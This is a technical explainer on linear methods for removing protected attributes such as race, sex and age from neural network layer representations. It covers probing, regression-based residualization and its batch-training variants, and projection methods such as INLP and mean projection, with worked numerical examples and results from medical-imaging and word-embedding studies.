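# Linear removal of protected attributes from neural network layer representations

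## What a network layer reveals about protected attributes

Linear removal of protected attributes is a group of techniques for editing the numbers inside a neural network so that no linear model can predict a characteristic such as race, sex or age from them. A protected attribute is any characteristic that a model should not use or reveal. The techniques exist because a model usually picks up the attribute even when it is left out of the inputs. For example, a network that receives only a chest X-ray can produce internal numbers from which a simple formula recovers the patient's sex almost without error. Most of the methods use long-established statistics to find the part of those numbers that varies with the attribute, and subtract it. They need little computation and come with an exact guarantee, but the guarantee does not cover nonlinear models such as neural networks.

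### Inside a layer

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made of units. A unit multiplies every input it receives by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation:

a = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + b = w·v + b,

where v is the list of inputs and w the list of weights. An activation function then acts on that number. A very common one, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so 3 stays 3 and −2 becomes 0. Without some such bend between layers, the whole stack would collapse into one weighted sum and depth would buy nothing.

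For a given input, the outputs of all the units in a layer, listed in order, form a vector called the layer's representation, or embedding, of that input. In an image classifier, the layers up to and including the second-to-last turn the image into a representation, and the last layer weights its entries to produce a prediction. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) worked with a network whose second-to-last layer outputs 1,024 numbers per image.

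The outputs of a layer with d units for n people form an n × d data matrix H. Each row is one person's representation, and each column contains one unit's values across all the people.

### Four people and one unit

The smallest useful example has four people and one unit. The unit's pre-activations are 1 and 3 for the two people in group A, and 3 and 7 for the two in group B. All four values are positive, so a ReLU leaves them unchanged. The unit's inputs don't include group membership, yet its mean activation is 2 for group A and 5 for group B.

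To test whether such a unit reveals a person's group, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts the attribute from the representation while the network stays frozen. If group A is coded as 0 and group B as 1, the best guess without the unit is 0.5 for everybody, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. The best-fitting straight line through the four points is (3a − 1)/19. It predicts 0.11 for the person at 1, 0.42 for the two people at 3 and 1.05 for the person at 7, which reduces the error to 0.13. No probe that uses this unit alone can be perfect, because it can't distinguish the A person at 3 from the B person at 3.

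Published studies mostly score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The example has four such pairs. The B person has the higher value in three and the fourth is a tie, so the AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.875.

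What the probe exploits is the gap between 2 and 5. Linear information about an attribute means whatever a linear model can learn about it from a representation, and there is none exactly when all groups have the same mean vector. With Z for the attribute (the usual letter in erasure formulas; regression formulas have X) and h for a person's representation, the condition for two groups is

E[h | Z = 1] = E[h | Z = 0].

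In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) describe linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the attribute beats a constant guess under any convex loss, such as squared error or logistic loss. This property is provably equivalent to the groups having equal means. Because the condition concerns only means, one could equalize them without changing the fact that group B's values lie four apart and group A's only two apart.

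### How the attribute gets in

A layer can reveal a protected attribute partly because each unit's pre-activation is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. The gap between two groups' mean pre-activations is therefore w·(v̄_B − v̄_A), where w is the unit's weight vector and v̄_A and v̄_B are the groups' mean inputs; the bias cancels. If the mean inputs differ, the gap is zero only when w is perpendicular to their difference. Training a network to detect pneumonia does not specifically favor such weights.

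*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) made the problem famous by showing that networks can predict self-reported race from chest X-rays, a task that radiologists cannot do. The networks reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99 on three large collections. Body mass index alone gave only 0.55, and the patients' disease labels gave 0.61 at best, so neither could fully explain the result. In the experiment most relevant to layers, the team took a network trained only to detect disease, removed its last layer, froze the rest, and trained a new last layer to predict race from the second-to-last representation. It scored 0.80 for Asian, 0.86 for Black and 0.84 for White patients.

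This also happens outside medicine. Song and Shmatikov (2019) showed in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* that a network trained to classify faces by gender also learns to recognize race, including races absent from its training data. Within medicine, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* extends the frozen-layer test to eye and skin images and finds the same result.

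More recent work studies foundation models, which are large networks pretrained once on big image collections and reused for many tasks. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, probed a chest X-ray model called CheXzero on 480 scans balanced by age, sex and race. Three radiologists who read the same scans did barely better than guessing when identifying race. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, probed six networks that had never seen the test hospital's images. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, compared three networks closely. The figures below are AUROCs from linear probes on frozen chest X-ray representations.

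| Source | Network | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | disease classifier | – | 0.80–0.86 | – |
| Glocker and colleagues | disease classifier | above 0.90 | 0.78–0.80 | – |
| Yang and colleagues | CheXzero | 0.92 | 0.78 (Black) | 0.94 (ages 18–40) |
| Kim and colleagues | six networks | 0.94 | 0.83 (Black or White) | – |
| Askari and Golnari | BiomedCLIP | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
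| Askari and Golnari | DINOv2 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Askari and Golnari | RAD-DINO | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

The rows come from different patients and use different race and age groups, so small differences between studies mean little. RAD-DINO's pretraining data also included the collection used for its test, which probably inflates its scores. The broad pattern is still fairly consistent. Sex can be recovered very accurately, and race less accurately but well above chance.

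In the table, all three attributes are easier to recover from the representations of DINOv2, which was trained on general images, than from those of BiomedCLIP, a biomedical model. So medical training cannot be what puts the attributes there. Glocker and colleagues had already made this point with better controls. They ran the frozen-layer race test on a network trained only on everyday photographs and got 0.77 to 0.79, essentially the same as the disease classifier. A network with random weights still scored 0.67 to 0.75. Banerjee and colleagues had taken their own result as a sign that disease models learn racial cues during training and use them in their decisions. A probe cannot establish that much, because its success shows only that information about the attribute was in the image and remained after the layers processed it.

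A layer may still encode a protected attribute even when a linear probe fails to detect it. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports that, for some of the models tested, a linear probe failed to classify race but a small neural network trained on the same embeddings succeeded.

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* plots patients along the four directions in which their representations vary most. Men and women are visibly shifted apart along all four directions in the foundation model, but no such separation appears in a network trained on diagnoses from a single dataset.

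### Two reasons to remove it

Suppose a layer does encode sex. Whether that matters depends on who will do what with the representation.

How strongly a layer encodes an attribute is a poor guide to how much the predictions depend on it, because the classifier's last layer may give the relevant direction no weight. Kim and colleagues tested this by subtracting the linear part of one attribute at a time from the embeddings and retraining the classifiers that detect findings such as an enlarged heart. Their probes recovered sex best, at 0.942, but removing it lowered the AUROC for findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to recover, at 0.774, but removing it lowered the AUROC by 0.018.

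If the aim is fairer decisions, information about sex that the last layer ignores does no harm. Fairness depends on the output, and the two most discussed criteria are demographic parity and equalized odds. Demographic parity holds when every group receives positive decisions at the same rate. Equalized odds, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced, holds when the decision is independent of the attribute among people with the same true outcome. The two can conflict. If a disease is more common in one group, a perfectly accurate diagnosis satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity. Removing an attribute from a layer doesn't directly target either criterion, so whether it helps with either must be tested.

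The other aim is to share embeddings without disclosing the attribute. Hospitals increasingly exchange embeddings instead of raw images because embeddings take less storage and training further models on them takes less computation. He and colleagues describe a case where a hospital releases embeddings for one authorized task, such as detecting a collapsed lung. A recipient who knows a sensitive fact about some of the patients trains a probe on their embeddings and uses it to infer that fact about the rest. In their case study, the fact is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past invasive treatment. This disclosure is a problem whether or not any diagnosis depends on the attribute. Sex at 0.942 is close to full disclosure, even though it hardly affects the findings. The attacker can also use any model, linear or not, so this aim is harder for a removal method to achieve than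 the first.

Removing protected attributes does not protect every kind of privacy. Askari and Golnari studied membership inference, where an attacker tries to work out whether a patient's record was in the training set. In all 72 comparisons on their main dataset, how strongly a model encoded a patient's demographics was practically unrelated to how exposed that patient was to this attack.

### Projecting across people and across units

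The operation behind nearly all of these methods is projection. To project a vector onto a line is to replace it with the nearest point on that line, the shadow it would cast at right angles. Subtract the shadow, and what remains is perpendicular to the line. Removal methods keep the remainder. Take the point (3, 1) and the diagonal line through (1, 1): the shadow is (2, 2) and the remainder is (1, −1), which contains nothing of the diagonal. Doing it again changes nothing. For a direction u of length one, the remainder of a vector v is

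v − (u·v)u = (I − uuᵀ)v,

where I is the identity matrix. The same idea works for a plane or a larger subspace in place of a line.

One can project either the columns or the rows of the data matrix H. The two projections do different things, but they are easy to mix up because their formulas look alike.

Projecting across people works on the columns of the layer matrix H, which have one entry per person. In the four-person example, the unit's column is (1, 3, 3, 7). The attribute's column, (0, 0, 1, 1), and a column of ones for the overall level form a second matrix, X. *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities* (Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues, 2024) gives the projection onto all linear combinations of X's columns as P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. The corrected layer is (I − P)H. Because P has a row and a column for every person, it applies only to the people it was built from. *Post-hoc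 Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues, 2023) applies this correction to chest X-rays. New patients need a new projection built from their own age, sex and race, so someone must know these attributes when the correction is applied.

Projecting across units works on the rows of H. Each row is one person's representation, a vector with one coordinate per unit, and the projection removes a direction along which the groups differ. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, takes the difference between the mean vectors of the two sexes, does the same for people aged 60 or over and younger people, and removes both directions from every image's vector. With a single direction u, the corrected layer is H(I − uuᵀ). Because the rows and columns of I − uuᵀ correspond to units rather than people, the fitted matrix can be applied unchanged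 to anyone, without knowing their sex.

Removing a direction also removes everything else that lay along it. In the four-person example, the layer has one unit and so only one direction, and removing it sets all four people's values to zero. Instead, projecting the unit's column across the four people closes the gap between 2 and 5 and keeps the differences within each group.

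## Regressing the attribute out of a layer

Projecting a unit's column across people is the same as running an ordinary linear regression, keeping the errors and throwing away the fit. If f is one unit's column and X is the attribute matrix with its column of ones, least squares finds the coefficients β that bring Xβ as close to f as possible:

β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀf.

The fitted column Xβ is the part of the unit that the attribute accounts for linearly. Residualization, which many papers call orthogonalization, subtracts that part and keeps the residual:

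r = f − Xβ = (I − X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ)f.

Doing this to every unit corrects the whole layer. The formula works equally well on pre-activations and on the outputs of the activation function.

For the four people, whose values are 1, 3, 3 and 7, the regression gives β = (2, 3), meaning that group A's mean is 2 and group B's is 3 higher. The fitted values are 2, 2, 5 and 5, so the residuals are −1, 1, −2 and 2, which average zero in each group.

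To check that nothing linear remains, regress the residual on X again. The new coefficients are

(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀr = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀf − (XᵀX)⁻¹(XᵀX)(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀf = β − β = 0.

The residuals r satisfy Xᵀr = 0, where X has a column of ones and a 0/1 column marking group B. The column of ones makes the residuals sum to zero overall, and the 0/1 column makes them sum to zero in group B, so they also sum to zero in group A. The corrected unit is therefore linearly guarded, at least among the people in the regression. Any weighted sum of corrected units has the same property, so a linear classifier that reads the corrected layer directly gives both groups the same mean score. A ReLU between the layer and the classifier can make the group means differ again.

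An attribute with k categories needs k − 1 columns of zeros and ones, and the residuals then average zero in each category. If age is a single column, the regression removes only a straight-line trend, so a unit whose activation is high for both the young and the old would keep most of that pattern. With one column for sex and one for race, the residuals average zero for women and for Black patients, but not necessarily for Black women. Making that average zero too would take an extra column for the combination.

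### Why the column of ones matters

The proof above holds for any X, including a badly chosen one. Suppose X contains only the attribute column (0, 0, 1, 1). The single coefficient is then group B's mean, 5, and the residuals are 1, 3, −2 and 2. Group B now averages zero but group A still averages 2, so group B's mean has gone from 3 above group A's to 2 below it.

Repeating the same regression would not expose the mistake, because without an intercept it returns a coefficient of zero. A probe with an intercept would expose it, since it could learn that low values now indicate group B and reach an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.875 before the correction. In general, regressing on a single 0/1 column without an intercept sets the mean of the group coded 1 to zero and leaves the other group unchanged. The two means match only if the other group's mean was already zero.

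Adding the column of ones fixes this, and so does centring the attribute, which means subtracting its average to get (−½, −½, ½, ½). With the centred attribute, the coefficient is 3 and the residuals are 2.5, 4.5, 1.5 and 5.5. Both groups then have a mean of 3.5, and the overall mean is unchanged. Centring the unit instead of the attribute does not work, because the group means are then −1.5 and 0.

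Some recent papers include the intercept explicitly. The credit-risk model in *findr* (2026) puts the intercept in the matrix that it projects away, and *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) gives it a separate term. Other papers leave it implicit, and readers can easily miss it when copying the formula.

### From tables to network layers

Before the method was used on networks, He, Burghardt and Lerman (2019) applied it to the columns of ordinary data tables, such as credit records, in *Learning Fair and Interpretable Representations via Linear Orthogonalization*. They first centre every column, including the protected ones, so the regression needs no intercept. Among all columns uncorrelated with the protected attributes, the residual correlates most strongly with the original column. In their three datasets, the average correlation between corrected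 and original columns was 0.993 or 0.994, so the corrected columns kept nearly all of their meaning.

They also added a parameter λ to control the strength of the correction. If x is a centred column and r its residual, the model receives r + λ(x − r). Setting λ to 0 removes the whole gap, and setting it to 1 restores the original data. In the four-person example, λ = 0.5 would leave a gap of 1.5.

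They proved that a linear regression of an outcome on the fully corrected columns gives each column the same coefficient it would get in a regression on the original columns plus the protected attributes. Residualizing therefore controls for the attribute and then leaves its own contribution out of the prediction. The proof does not extend to logistic regression, where the coefficients were only similar.

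In one early test, He, Burghardt and Lerman predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, with age as the protected attribute. They trained five kinds of model on corrected columns and got accuracies of 0.84 or 0.85, compared with 0.75 for always guessing the more common outcome. They then tried to infer the age group from the models' predictions. For three of the models, they did no better than the majority guess of 0.67. For a support vector machine and a random forest, both nonlinear, they reached 0.73 and 0.72, so some information about age had survived a correction that was exact for linear models.

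Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) moved the regression inside the network in *Metadata Normalization*. Their layer subtracts the part of the units' values that the attributes account for and passes on the residual. The network trains with this layer in place, so later layers cannot rely on the part that the regression removes. The published equations do not show a column of ones, so anyone who builds the layer from them should add one or centre the attributes.

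The difficulty is that networks train on small random batches of people, while β depends on everybody, and the unit's values change after every training step. Lu and colleagues split the formula into two factors. The first, (XᵀX)⁻¹, contains only attributes, so they compute it once from all N people in the training set. The second is a sum over people, which they estimate from the M people in the current batch:

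β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹ · (N/M) · Σ xᵢfᵢ,

where xᵢ is person i's row of X, fᵢ is the unit's value for that person, and the sum runs over the batch.

This estimate is noisy when batches are small. In batches of two drawn from the four people, the A person at 1 and the B person at 7 give an estimated gap of 6, while the two people at 3 give a gap of 0. A batch with both B people gives 10, because the formula scales up their total as if group B were twice its real size. The estimates for the six possible pairs average exactly 3, the true gap, but they range from −4 to 10.

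At test time there may be only one person to correct. During training the layer therefore keeps a running average of the coefficients,

β ← ηβ̂ + (1 − η)β,

where η sets how much weight the newest batch gets. For a new person, the layer subtracts xβ with the stored β. If the stored coefficients are (2, 3), a new member of group B with a pre-activation of 6 gets 6 − 5 = 1. The groups' means among new people will match only as well as the stored coefficients fit them.

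### Keeping what belongs to the task label

If a disease is more common in group B, a unit that detects the disease will have a higher mean activation in group B. Plain residualization removes that difference as well. This can make the diagnosis less accurate, and it can even make group membership easier to predict from the unit among people with the same diagnosis.

Lu and colleagues offer a variant for this situation. They add the task label y to the regression,

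f = Xβ_X + yβ_y + r,

but subtract only Xβ_X, so that the part belonging to the label stays in. Suppose that everyone in the four-person example except the A person at 1 has the disease. The regression then credits 2 units to the disease and 2 to belonging to group B. Subtracting the group's 2 turns 1, 3, 3 and 7 into 1, 3, 1 and 5. Among the three people with the disease, the A person is at 3 and the two B people average 3, so the groups match. Overall, group A averages 2 and group B averages 3. The variant therefore gives up linear guardedness across the whole population, because a linear probe can still exploit the remaining gap of 1. New people don't need a known label, since the correction uses only β_X.

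### The synthetic test and the face images

Corrections are hard to test on real data because nobody knows how accurate an unbiased model should be. Lu and colleagues therefore built a dataset for which this accuracy can be calculated. It has two groups of 1,000 small images, and the network must tell the groups apart. Each image contains two kinds of blurred spots. The strength of the first kind is the legitimate cue, and the strength of the second represents the protected attribute. Both strengths range from 1 to 4 in the first group and from 3 to 6 in the second.

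A model that uses only the legitimate cue has to guess when the cue's strength is between 3 and 4, which happens for a third of the images. Its best possible accuracy is 2/3 + 1/6, or 83.3%. A model that uses both cues has to guess only when both fall in the overlap, for about one image in nine, so it can reach roughly 94.4%. Accuracy well above 83.3% is therefore a sign that the model also uses the other cue.

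The team compared an uncorrected network with two corrected ones. In one, they corrected only a fully connected layer, where every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. In the other, they also corrected the earlier convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. The table gives each network's accuracy, with the squared distance correlation between a layer's units and the attribute in brackets. This correlation measures both linear and nonlinear dependence, and is zero only if the units and the attribute are independent.

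| Network | Batches of 200 | Batches of 1,000 | Batches of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 94.1% (0.399) | 94.1% (0.464) | 94.1% (0.479) |
| Fully connected layer corrected | 90.7% (0.189) | 86.7% (0.043) | 82.4% (0.028) |
| Convolutional layers corrected too | 89.5% (0.181) | 82.8% (0.017) | 83.4% (0.003) |

The uncorrected network used both cues almost perfectly. With batches of 2,000, correcting all the layers brought accuracy to 83.4% and removed nearly all dependence on the attribute. Correcting the convolutional layers as well helped at every batch size, perhaps because a series of linear corrections with nonlinear steps between them can gradually reduce a nonlinear relationship.

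These conditions are close to ideal, though. A batch of 2,000 is the entire dataset, so the regression has no sampling noise, and Lu and colleagues describe the baseline figure as training accuracy. With batches of 200, which is large for many image networks, both corrected networks still relied considerably on the protected attribute.

The results on real faces are more modest. The team fine-tuned a standard image network to classify 1,253 photographs of members of parliament by gender, with skin shade on a six-point scale as the attribute. Correcting the fully connected layer raised accuracy for the darkest shade from 87.6% to 90.9%, and correcting a convolutional layer as well raised it to 91.0%. For the lightest shade, the same corrections raised accuracy from 95.2% to 95.9% and 96.2%. The difference between the lightest and darkest shades shrank from 7.6 points to about 5, and no shade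 lost accuracy when both layers were corrected. Dependence on shade fell from 0.14 to 0.06 for women but rose from 0.05 to 0.08 for men.

In a third experiment, the team removed the influence of the background scene from a network that recognizes actions in video. Dependence on the scene fell from 0.307 to 0.182, and the network's average precision fell from 42.4% to 40.3%. A scene can help identify an action, so some of that loss in precision may come from removing legitimate information.

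### Repairing the batch problem

The first repair came from an overlapping team. Vento, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models*, stopped solving for β in each batch and made it a set of trainable numbers, like the network's weights. The training objective becomes

task loss on (f − Xβ) + γ‖f − Xβ‖²,

where the second term is the regression's squared error and γ sets its importance. In practice training alternates. One step adjusts β to reduce the regression error while the network's weights stay fixed, and the next adjusts the weights to improve the task while β stays fixed. Because β changes gradually, it accumulates evidence from all the batches, and batch size matters much less. The price is exactness. At any given moment β only approximates the least-squares solution, so the algebraic guarantee no longer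 strictly applies.

On the synthetic images, the penalty version gave consistent results at every batch size. Vento and colleagues also classified 1,262 brain scans from three studies by HIV infection and cognitive impairment, with scanner site, age and sex as the attributes to remove. Here the penalty mainly improved accuracy. With batches of 20, the original correction reached 41.2%, the penalty version 51.3% and an uncorrected network 48.8%. The two methods removed the attributes about equally well, though the original did slightly better on scanner site. The correlation between the network's outputs and age fell from 0.431 without correction to 0.235 with the original method and 0.213 with the penalty, so neither came near to removing age completely.

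Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization*, found that γ was hard to tune and that results varied widely between runs. Their recursive version goes back to the exact regression formula but updates it person by person. It stores two running quantities: the inverse of R = Σxᵢxᵢᵀ and the sum Q = Σxᵢfᵢ. When a new person with attribute row x arrives, a standard identity gives the new inverse without starting over:

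R⁻¹ ← R⁻¹ − (R⁻¹xxᵀR⁻¹)/(1 + xᵀR⁻¹x).

The coefficients are then β = R⁻¹Q. If a fifth person from group B arrives with a pre-activation of 8, group B's mean rises from 5 to 6, and β moves from (2, 3) to (2, 4), which matches a fresh regression on all five people. The layer no longer needs large batches or the whole dataset in advance, so it suits data that arrive in stages over several years. It also suits vision transformers, which process each example separately. The method is still approximate because Q contains values that the network produced earlier in training, when its weights were different.

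Shah and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic images in five stages, with both the legitimate cue and the attribute changing across the stages. After the last stage, the recursive network's accuracy differed from the ideal by 0.02 on average, compared with 0.05 for the penalty version and 0.28 for an uncorrected network.

Their most informative comparison on real data used 10,686 brain scans of children. The task was to classify sex, and the attribute to remove was a score for puberty, which is on average more advanced in girls of that age. Dependence is again measured by the squared distance correlation.

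| Network | Accuracy | Dependence, boys | Dependence, girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.9% | 0.013 | 0.022 |
| Original correction | 87.6% | 0.033 | 0.062 |
| Penalty version | 86.4% | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Recursive version | 85.1% | 0.010 | 0.009 |

The batches had 128 scans, the most that fitted in memory. At that size, the original correction increased the dependence, nearly tripling it for girls. The recursive version lowered accuracy by almost two points and reduced the dependence most for girls, but the penalty version reduced it more for boys. The recursive version also narrowed the accuracy gap between the sexes, from 2.9 points in the uncorrected network to 0.2 points.

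The position of the correction layer can matter more than its version. On 10,015 images of skin lesions, with age as the attribute, Shah and colleagues put the recursive correction in a vision transformer just before its final output. Accuracy fell from 71.0% to 69.2%, and dependence on age fell from 0.086 to 0.048. When they also corrected every block of the transformer, accuracy dropped to 55.0% or 52.9%, depending on the position within the block, and dependence on age was higher than with the single correction. In the synthetic images, by contrast, correcting more layers helped.

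### Correcting a finished network

All of these layers require training or retraining the network. Weber and colleagues instead left three chest X-ray networks frozen and regressed age, sex and race out of their embeddings. One was Google's foundation model, which produces 1,376 numbers per image. They used two large American collections, the first of which, MIMIC, gave them 181,342 training scans and 3,041 test scans. They corrected the training and test embeddings separately.

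The team first trained logistic regressions to detect findings from the uncorrected embeddings, then measured how strongly the resulting scores were associated with the attributes. For fluid around the lungs, with Google's embeddings, ten more years of age raised the predicted odds by about 52%, and being Black rather than White halved them. After the correction, every coefficient was exactly 0 with a p-value of 1. The algebra guarantees this for any linear score on a residualized embedding, so the result confirms only that the team did the projection properly, including the intercept.

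Linear probes are a somewhat harder test, since they learn on one set of patients and predict on another. After correction, their AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.507 for predicting sex and from 0.871 to 0.509 for identifying Black patients. Their average error in predicting age rose from 8.0 to 11.0 years. Weber and colleagues conclude that nobody can recover the attributes from corrected embeddings any more, but they tried only linear models, so the evidence supports only the claim that linear models can't recover them.

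Diagnostic performance, as measured by AUROC, changed little. Averaged over the labels, the AUROC for Google's embeddings fell from 0.789 to 0.778. In the second collection, CheXpert, it rose from 0.710 to 0.723 for another network. But AUROC only measures ranking. In the supplementary results for Google's embeddings, the classifier flagged 49% of patients with fluid around the lungs, down from 61%. A hospital that switched to corrected embeddings would probably have to reset its decision thresholds. Differences between patient groups usually narrowed but did not disappear. In one subgroup, AUROC was 12.5% below the overall figure before the correction and 7.8% below it afterward.

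Correcting predictions after training also cannot undo what the network has learned, as *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, 2026) shows. Suppose age affects an outcome directly, and a network must predict the outcome from a brain scan alone. The network will learn to estimate age from the scan and use the estimate. If two people are both 60, but one's brain looks 70 and the other's looks 50, residualizing on true age subtracts the same amount from both predictions. Their predictions still differ because of their apparent ages, even though predictions no longer correlate with true age.

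They measured the effect by training a network to detect high alcohol consumption from scans in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They made age a misleading clue in one version of the training data, then tested on people for whom age was uninformative. The AUROC was 0.702 after training on balanced data and 0.614 after training on the misleading data. Residualizing the last layer's features on age and refitting the classifier raised it only to 0.638. It was 0.624 when they averaged each prediction over the ages in the training set, so that a person's own age could not help. Their alternative reached 0.686. It keeps age as an explicit variable in the final regression, fits that regression on people not used to train the rest of the network, and then averages over ages in the same way.

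### Knowing the attribute at the moment of use

Even with stored coefficients, the attribute must be known for each new person, because the amount to subtract depends on it. He et al. (2026), who study hospitals that share embeddings, point out that this requirement applies to every embedding released. Hospitals usually record age and sex but often lack data on race, which lenders and employers may not be allowed to collect.

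Fitting a new projection for new patients, as Weber and colleagues do, also requires enough patients, and they suggest at least ten per attribute. With only one patient, the regression fits every unit perfectly, so the correction replaces the whole embedding with zeros. Weber and colleagues say the method works by construction even in this case, but it removes the attribute only by removing everything else too. Stored coefficients avoid this problem. In their test, Pfeuffer and colleagues applied coefficients from the training data to each new person's age.

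Errors in the recorded attribute cause errors in the correction. If a clerk enters a member of group B as A, the correction subtracts 2 instead of 5, and a pre-activation of 7 becomes 5, far above everyone else's. In simulations with noisy attributes, Pfeuffer and colleagues found that part of the bias remained however much data they added. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* estimates a missing attribute, which has a similar weakness because the regression then removes the estimate rather than the attribute itself.

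Weber and colleagues suggest that people who control the classifier could avoid the requirement by using training patients with known attributes to correct the classifier's weights instead of the embeddings. The finished model would then need only the image.

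## Projecting out the directions that carry the attribute

Linear erasure fits one fixed map to data from people whose attribute is recorded, then applies that map to everyone, so it can be used on a new person without knowing their attribute. The map is a projection in the space of the layer's units, not across people.

In the formulas below, x is one representation, a column vector with one entry for each of the d units, and Z is the attribute, coded 0 for group A and 1 for group B. Over everyone in both groups, x has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the units, and the other entries are the covariances between units.

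The one-unit example is too small to show how the methods differ, so suppose a layer has two units. The two people in group A are at (−2, −1) and (0, 1), and the two in group B are at (0, −1) and (2, 1). The first unit averages −1 in group A and 1 in group B, while the second averages 0 in both. A linear probe can still use the second unit to help separate the groups, because x₁ − x₂ is −1 for everyone in group A and 1 for everyone in group B.

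### The gender direction

An influential early version dealt with words instead of people. It used a word embedding, which assigns each word a vector so that words with similar uses lie close together. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues studied 26,377 words from an embedding trained on Google News. They used the embedding to generate 150 analogies to the pair "she" and "he". At least half of the raters judged each of 29 analogies, such as "nurse" and "surgeon", to be a stereotype.

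To find where gender sits in the embedding, Bolukbasi et al. (2016) took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and subtracted one vector in each pair from the other. The ten differences were not parallel, partly because a word like "man" has other meanings, so they used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences varied most. This direction, g, accounted for most of the variance.

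The correction then has two steps. The first, neutralizing, takes every word on a list of gender-neutral words, subtracts its component along g, and rescales the remainder to length one:

w ← (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖.

The second step, equalizing, adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that their vectors differ only in their components along g, which are equal in size and opposite in sign. "Babysit" is then equally close to both words.

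Equalizing can remove too much. For example, "grandfather" can be a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation", but "grandmother" isn't used this way. Equalizing erases that difference, so Bolukbasi and colleagues also offered a softer version. A more serious problem is that the method removes too little. Ten hand-picked pairs determine g, and the procedure doesn't check whether other words still differ by gender along other directions.

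In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed all ten difference vectors, and a linear classifier could still separate male-associated from female-associated words with 80.7% accuracy. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) removed up to ten principal components of the same differences and saw no significant drop in accuracy. The two results don't quite agree, since ten components of ten vectors should span the same space, but most of the linear information survived in both cases.

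### Iterative nullspace projection

The 2020 paper replaced hand-picked directions with learned ones. Its method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the representations. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Project every representation onto the nullspace of w, which is the set of vectors with w·x = 0. The classifier now gives everyone the same score.
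3. Train a new classifier on the projected data and repeat, until no classifier beats guessing the more common group.

For an attribute with two groups, each round costs one dimension. The final map removes all the learned directions at once.

Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tried this on GloVe, another word embedding, using the 7,500 words furthest toward "he", the 7,500 furthest toward "she" and 7,500 neutral ones. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two gendered groups apart had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Removing just ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing ten hand-picked ones.

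A classifier's weight vector is the best direction for *predicting* the group, which is usually different from the direction in which the groups' means differ. This is a simpler explanation for the large number of rounds than the one they gave, that gender is spread over dozens or even hundreds of directions.

In the two-unit layer, the best linear predictor uses x₁ − x₂, so w = (1, −1). Projecting it out replaces both units with their average, (x₁ + x₂)/2. Group A now averages −0.5 on each unit and group B 0.5, so a second classifier can still learn something about the group. The second round removes the only remaining direction and leaves all four people at (0, 0), which erases all other information along with the group.

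The choice of classifier can make this worse. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) analyzed INLP with a support vector machine, which places its boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the groups. If the groups are separable, the boundary depends only on the points at their edges. The other points can lie anywhere behind those edges without affecting w, so removing w may barely bring the groups together.

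### Removing the gap between the means

Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed dropping the classifier. Their mean projection removes the direction

w = μ_B − μ_A,

where μ_A and μ_B are the groups' mean representations. The gap between the means lies entirely along w, so one projection closes it. In the two-unit layer w is (2, 0). Mean projection therefore sets the first unit to zero for everyone and leaves the second alone.

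On the GloVe vectors, one mean projection reduced gender classification accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to get as low. Mean projection also changed the rest of the embedding less. Of the 120 nearest neighbors checked, three for each of 40 random words, mean projection changed 8 and INLP changed 43.

INLP made similarities between word vectors agree better with human judgments, but most of the improvement came from having fewer dimensions, not from removing gender. After 35 rounds of INLP, the correlation with human judgments rose from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection raised it only to 0.385. To test whether the extra rounds were removing subtler traces of gender, an experiment followed one mean projection with 34 projections along random directions. This raised the correlation to 0.478 on average, and random projections alone raised it to 0.447. Researchers who use INLP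 to remove an attribute and see whether a network relies on it may therefore be measuring the effect of removing dozens of unrelated directions.

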